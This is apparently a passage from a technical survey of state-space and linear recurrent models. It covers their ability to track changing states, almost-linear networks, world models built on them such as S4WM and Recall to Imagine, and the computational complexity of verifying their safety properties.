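Mamba can hold a bit by a different method. An input that writes the bit sets *a* near 0 and the target to 1 or −1, and all other inputs set *a* so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) proves that state-space models can solve this task, on which transformers fail. But the stored value isn't an attractor, because every state stays where it is while *a* is 1, so nothing corrects an error.

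### Tracking a changing state

A world model often has to update its stored state. If pressing a button opens a closed door and closes an open one, the model has to track whether the number of presses is odd or even (its parity). A single unit can do this by changing its state h to 1 − h after each press and leaving it unchanged otherwise, which requires multiplying h by −1 at each press.

Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, prove that some such factor is necessary. With finite precision and a fixed number of layers, a linear recurrence can compute parity for sequences of every length only if at least one matrix has a negative or non-real eigenvalue. Otherwise, during a long run of presses, the computed state eventually stops changing, while the correct answer keeps alternating. Mamba's factors all lie between 0 and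 1, so it fails. The linear recurrent unit and S4D can have such eigenvalues, but they also fail, because their matrix is the same whether or not the button is pressed.

Grazzi and colleagues extended the range of Mamba's factors by replacing a with 2a − 1. They trained on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested on lengths from 40 to 256. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best score from three runs rose from 0 to 1 on parity, but only from 0.095 to 0.241 on modular arithmetic. Counting modulo 3 requires complex eigenvalues, which correspond to rotations, and real diagonal matrices don't have them. DeltaNet, a model with non-diagonal matrices, improved from 0.314 to 0.971 on the arithmetic task.

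Tasks in which the order of updates matters are harder. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, study a task in which the model must determine the arrangement that results from a sequence of rearrangements of five objects. They prove that S4 and Mamba can compute only what constant-depth circuits can. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory holds, neither model can solve the task for sequences of unlimited length. The same property that makes these models fast to train also limits them. Powers of one matrix and products of diagonal matrices are easy to compute in parallel, so the models never need a long chain of dependent steps.

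Merrill and colleagues found that an ordinary recurrent network with a single layer learned the task at every length they tested, while S4, Mamba and transformers needed more layers as the sequences got longer. They also tested a version in which the input sets a full matrix instead of a diagonal one. Its recurrence is still linear in the state, and a single layer also learned the task.

Shakerinava and colleagues worked out what adding layers of diagonal recurrence makes possible when the factors can be complex and depend on the input. With finite precision, one layer can track a set of reversible updates only if their order doesn't matter. A model with k layers can track the updates if and only if they can be broken down into k stages of this kind. Tracking all rearrangements of three objects takes two layers, one for rotating all three and one for swapping two. No number of layers is enough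 for all rearrangements of five objects. In practice, models often failed to learn tasks that they had enough layers to perform.

Shakerinava and colleagues prove that any state component that shrinks, grows or drifts under some update is useless for tracking reversible updates over unlimited lengths. This leaves only rotations, whose eigenvalues have modulus 1. Safety guarantees based on proofs that errors shrink to zero need moduli below 1, so the same component of a diagonal recurrence can't both provide this tracking and satisfy such a guarantee.

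### Keeping a few nonlinear units

In 2024, Brenner and colleagues introduced the almost-linear network, a compromise in which most units are linear and only a few are ReLUs. One such network, which models a cortical neuron, has just 64 linear regions. Eisenmann and colleagues give a closed formula for the trajectory until the state crosses into another region. For the continuous-time version, Brändle and colleagues use interval arithmetic to find the time of the next crossing, and compute the states before it directly instead of in small time steps.

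A network with a single ReLU can't have two attracting fixed points. Each of its two linear regions contains at most one isolated fixed point, and if both contain one, the determinants of I − J at the two points have opposite signs. This determinant is the product of all the values 1 − λ, which is positive at an attracting fixed point, so at most one of the two can attract. Two ReLUs are enough, since the mutually inhibiting pair of Ságodi and colleagues has two attracting fixed points when its weights are −1.01.

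Brenner and colleagues trained almost-linear networks on data from the chaotic Lorenz and Rössler systems and recovered the simplest known piecewise-linear descriptions of both. This shows that a few nonlinear units can produce complicated behavior, though a world model that predicts images may need more.

### World models with linear recurrences

Developers have already built world models on linear recurrences, mainly to improve memory and speed. Deng, Park and Ahn introduced one, S4WM, in 2023 and compared it with world models based on transformers and ordinary recurrent networks. S4WM had better long-term memory than the transformer models and was more efficient in training and imagination.

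Recall to Imagine, which Samsami, Zholus and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the gated recurrent unit of DreamerV3 with a state-space model. It set records on several memory tasks and exceeded human performance in Memory Maze, where an agent must remember the locations of objects. On standard control tasks and Atari games, it performed about as well as DreamerV3. Drama, a Mamba-based world model from the same year, scored competitively on Atari games with only 7 million parameters.

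In Recall to Imagine, the encoder computes z from the current observation alone, so during training the inputs to the recurrence are known in advance and the model can process a whole sequence in parallel. In imagination, however, the model samples z from a prediction based on h, so the recurrence's output feeds back into its input. The exact results then apply only to how the recurrence responds to a given sequence of actions and samples. An analyst could still use them to find how long each mode retains an input, but not which situations the imagined world settles into.

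### How hard verification is

Once nonlinear layers are included, proving properties of these models can be impossible in general. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, ask whether any input sequence makes a given model produce a chosen output. A safety check has this form if the output signals a violation. Their results depend on numerical precision and sequence length:

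| Setting | Fixed matrix | Diagonal, input-dependent matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited precision | undecidable | undecidable |
| Precision grows with the logarithm of the length | undecidable | undecidable |
| Fixed number of bits, any length | in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete for 6 bits or more |
| Explicit limit on the length | NP-complete | NP-complete |

A question is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it for every model. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though it may take an enormous amount of time. NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and no known algorithm solves all of them quickly.

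To prove undecidability, Alsmann and Lange build a three-layer model that checks whether its input describes a valid run of a simple computer with two counters. The counters are state components that the recurrence multiplies by exactly 1 at each step, so they can grow without limit. The proof therefore doesn't cover models in which every recurrence is strictly stable.

With a fixed number of bits, the model has finitely many states. Alsmann, Noori and Lange (2026), in *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics*, show that such models recognize only regular languages, the patterns a finite-state machine can recognize. Checking every state is still impractical. Under Alsmann and Lange's bound, the shortest sequence that produces the output can have up to 2²ᴸᵈᵇ steps, for L layers with d components of b bits each. For two layers of ten 8-bit components, that is about 10⁹⁶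 steps.

The case with a length limit is the most relevant to planning, because a planner looks only a limited number of steps ahead. If the predictions are deterministic, feeding them back leaves the problem in NP, since we can check a proposed action sequence by running the model once. Mixed-integer solvers often handle small problems of this kind. But a proof up to the planner's horizon doesn't cover the steps beyond it.
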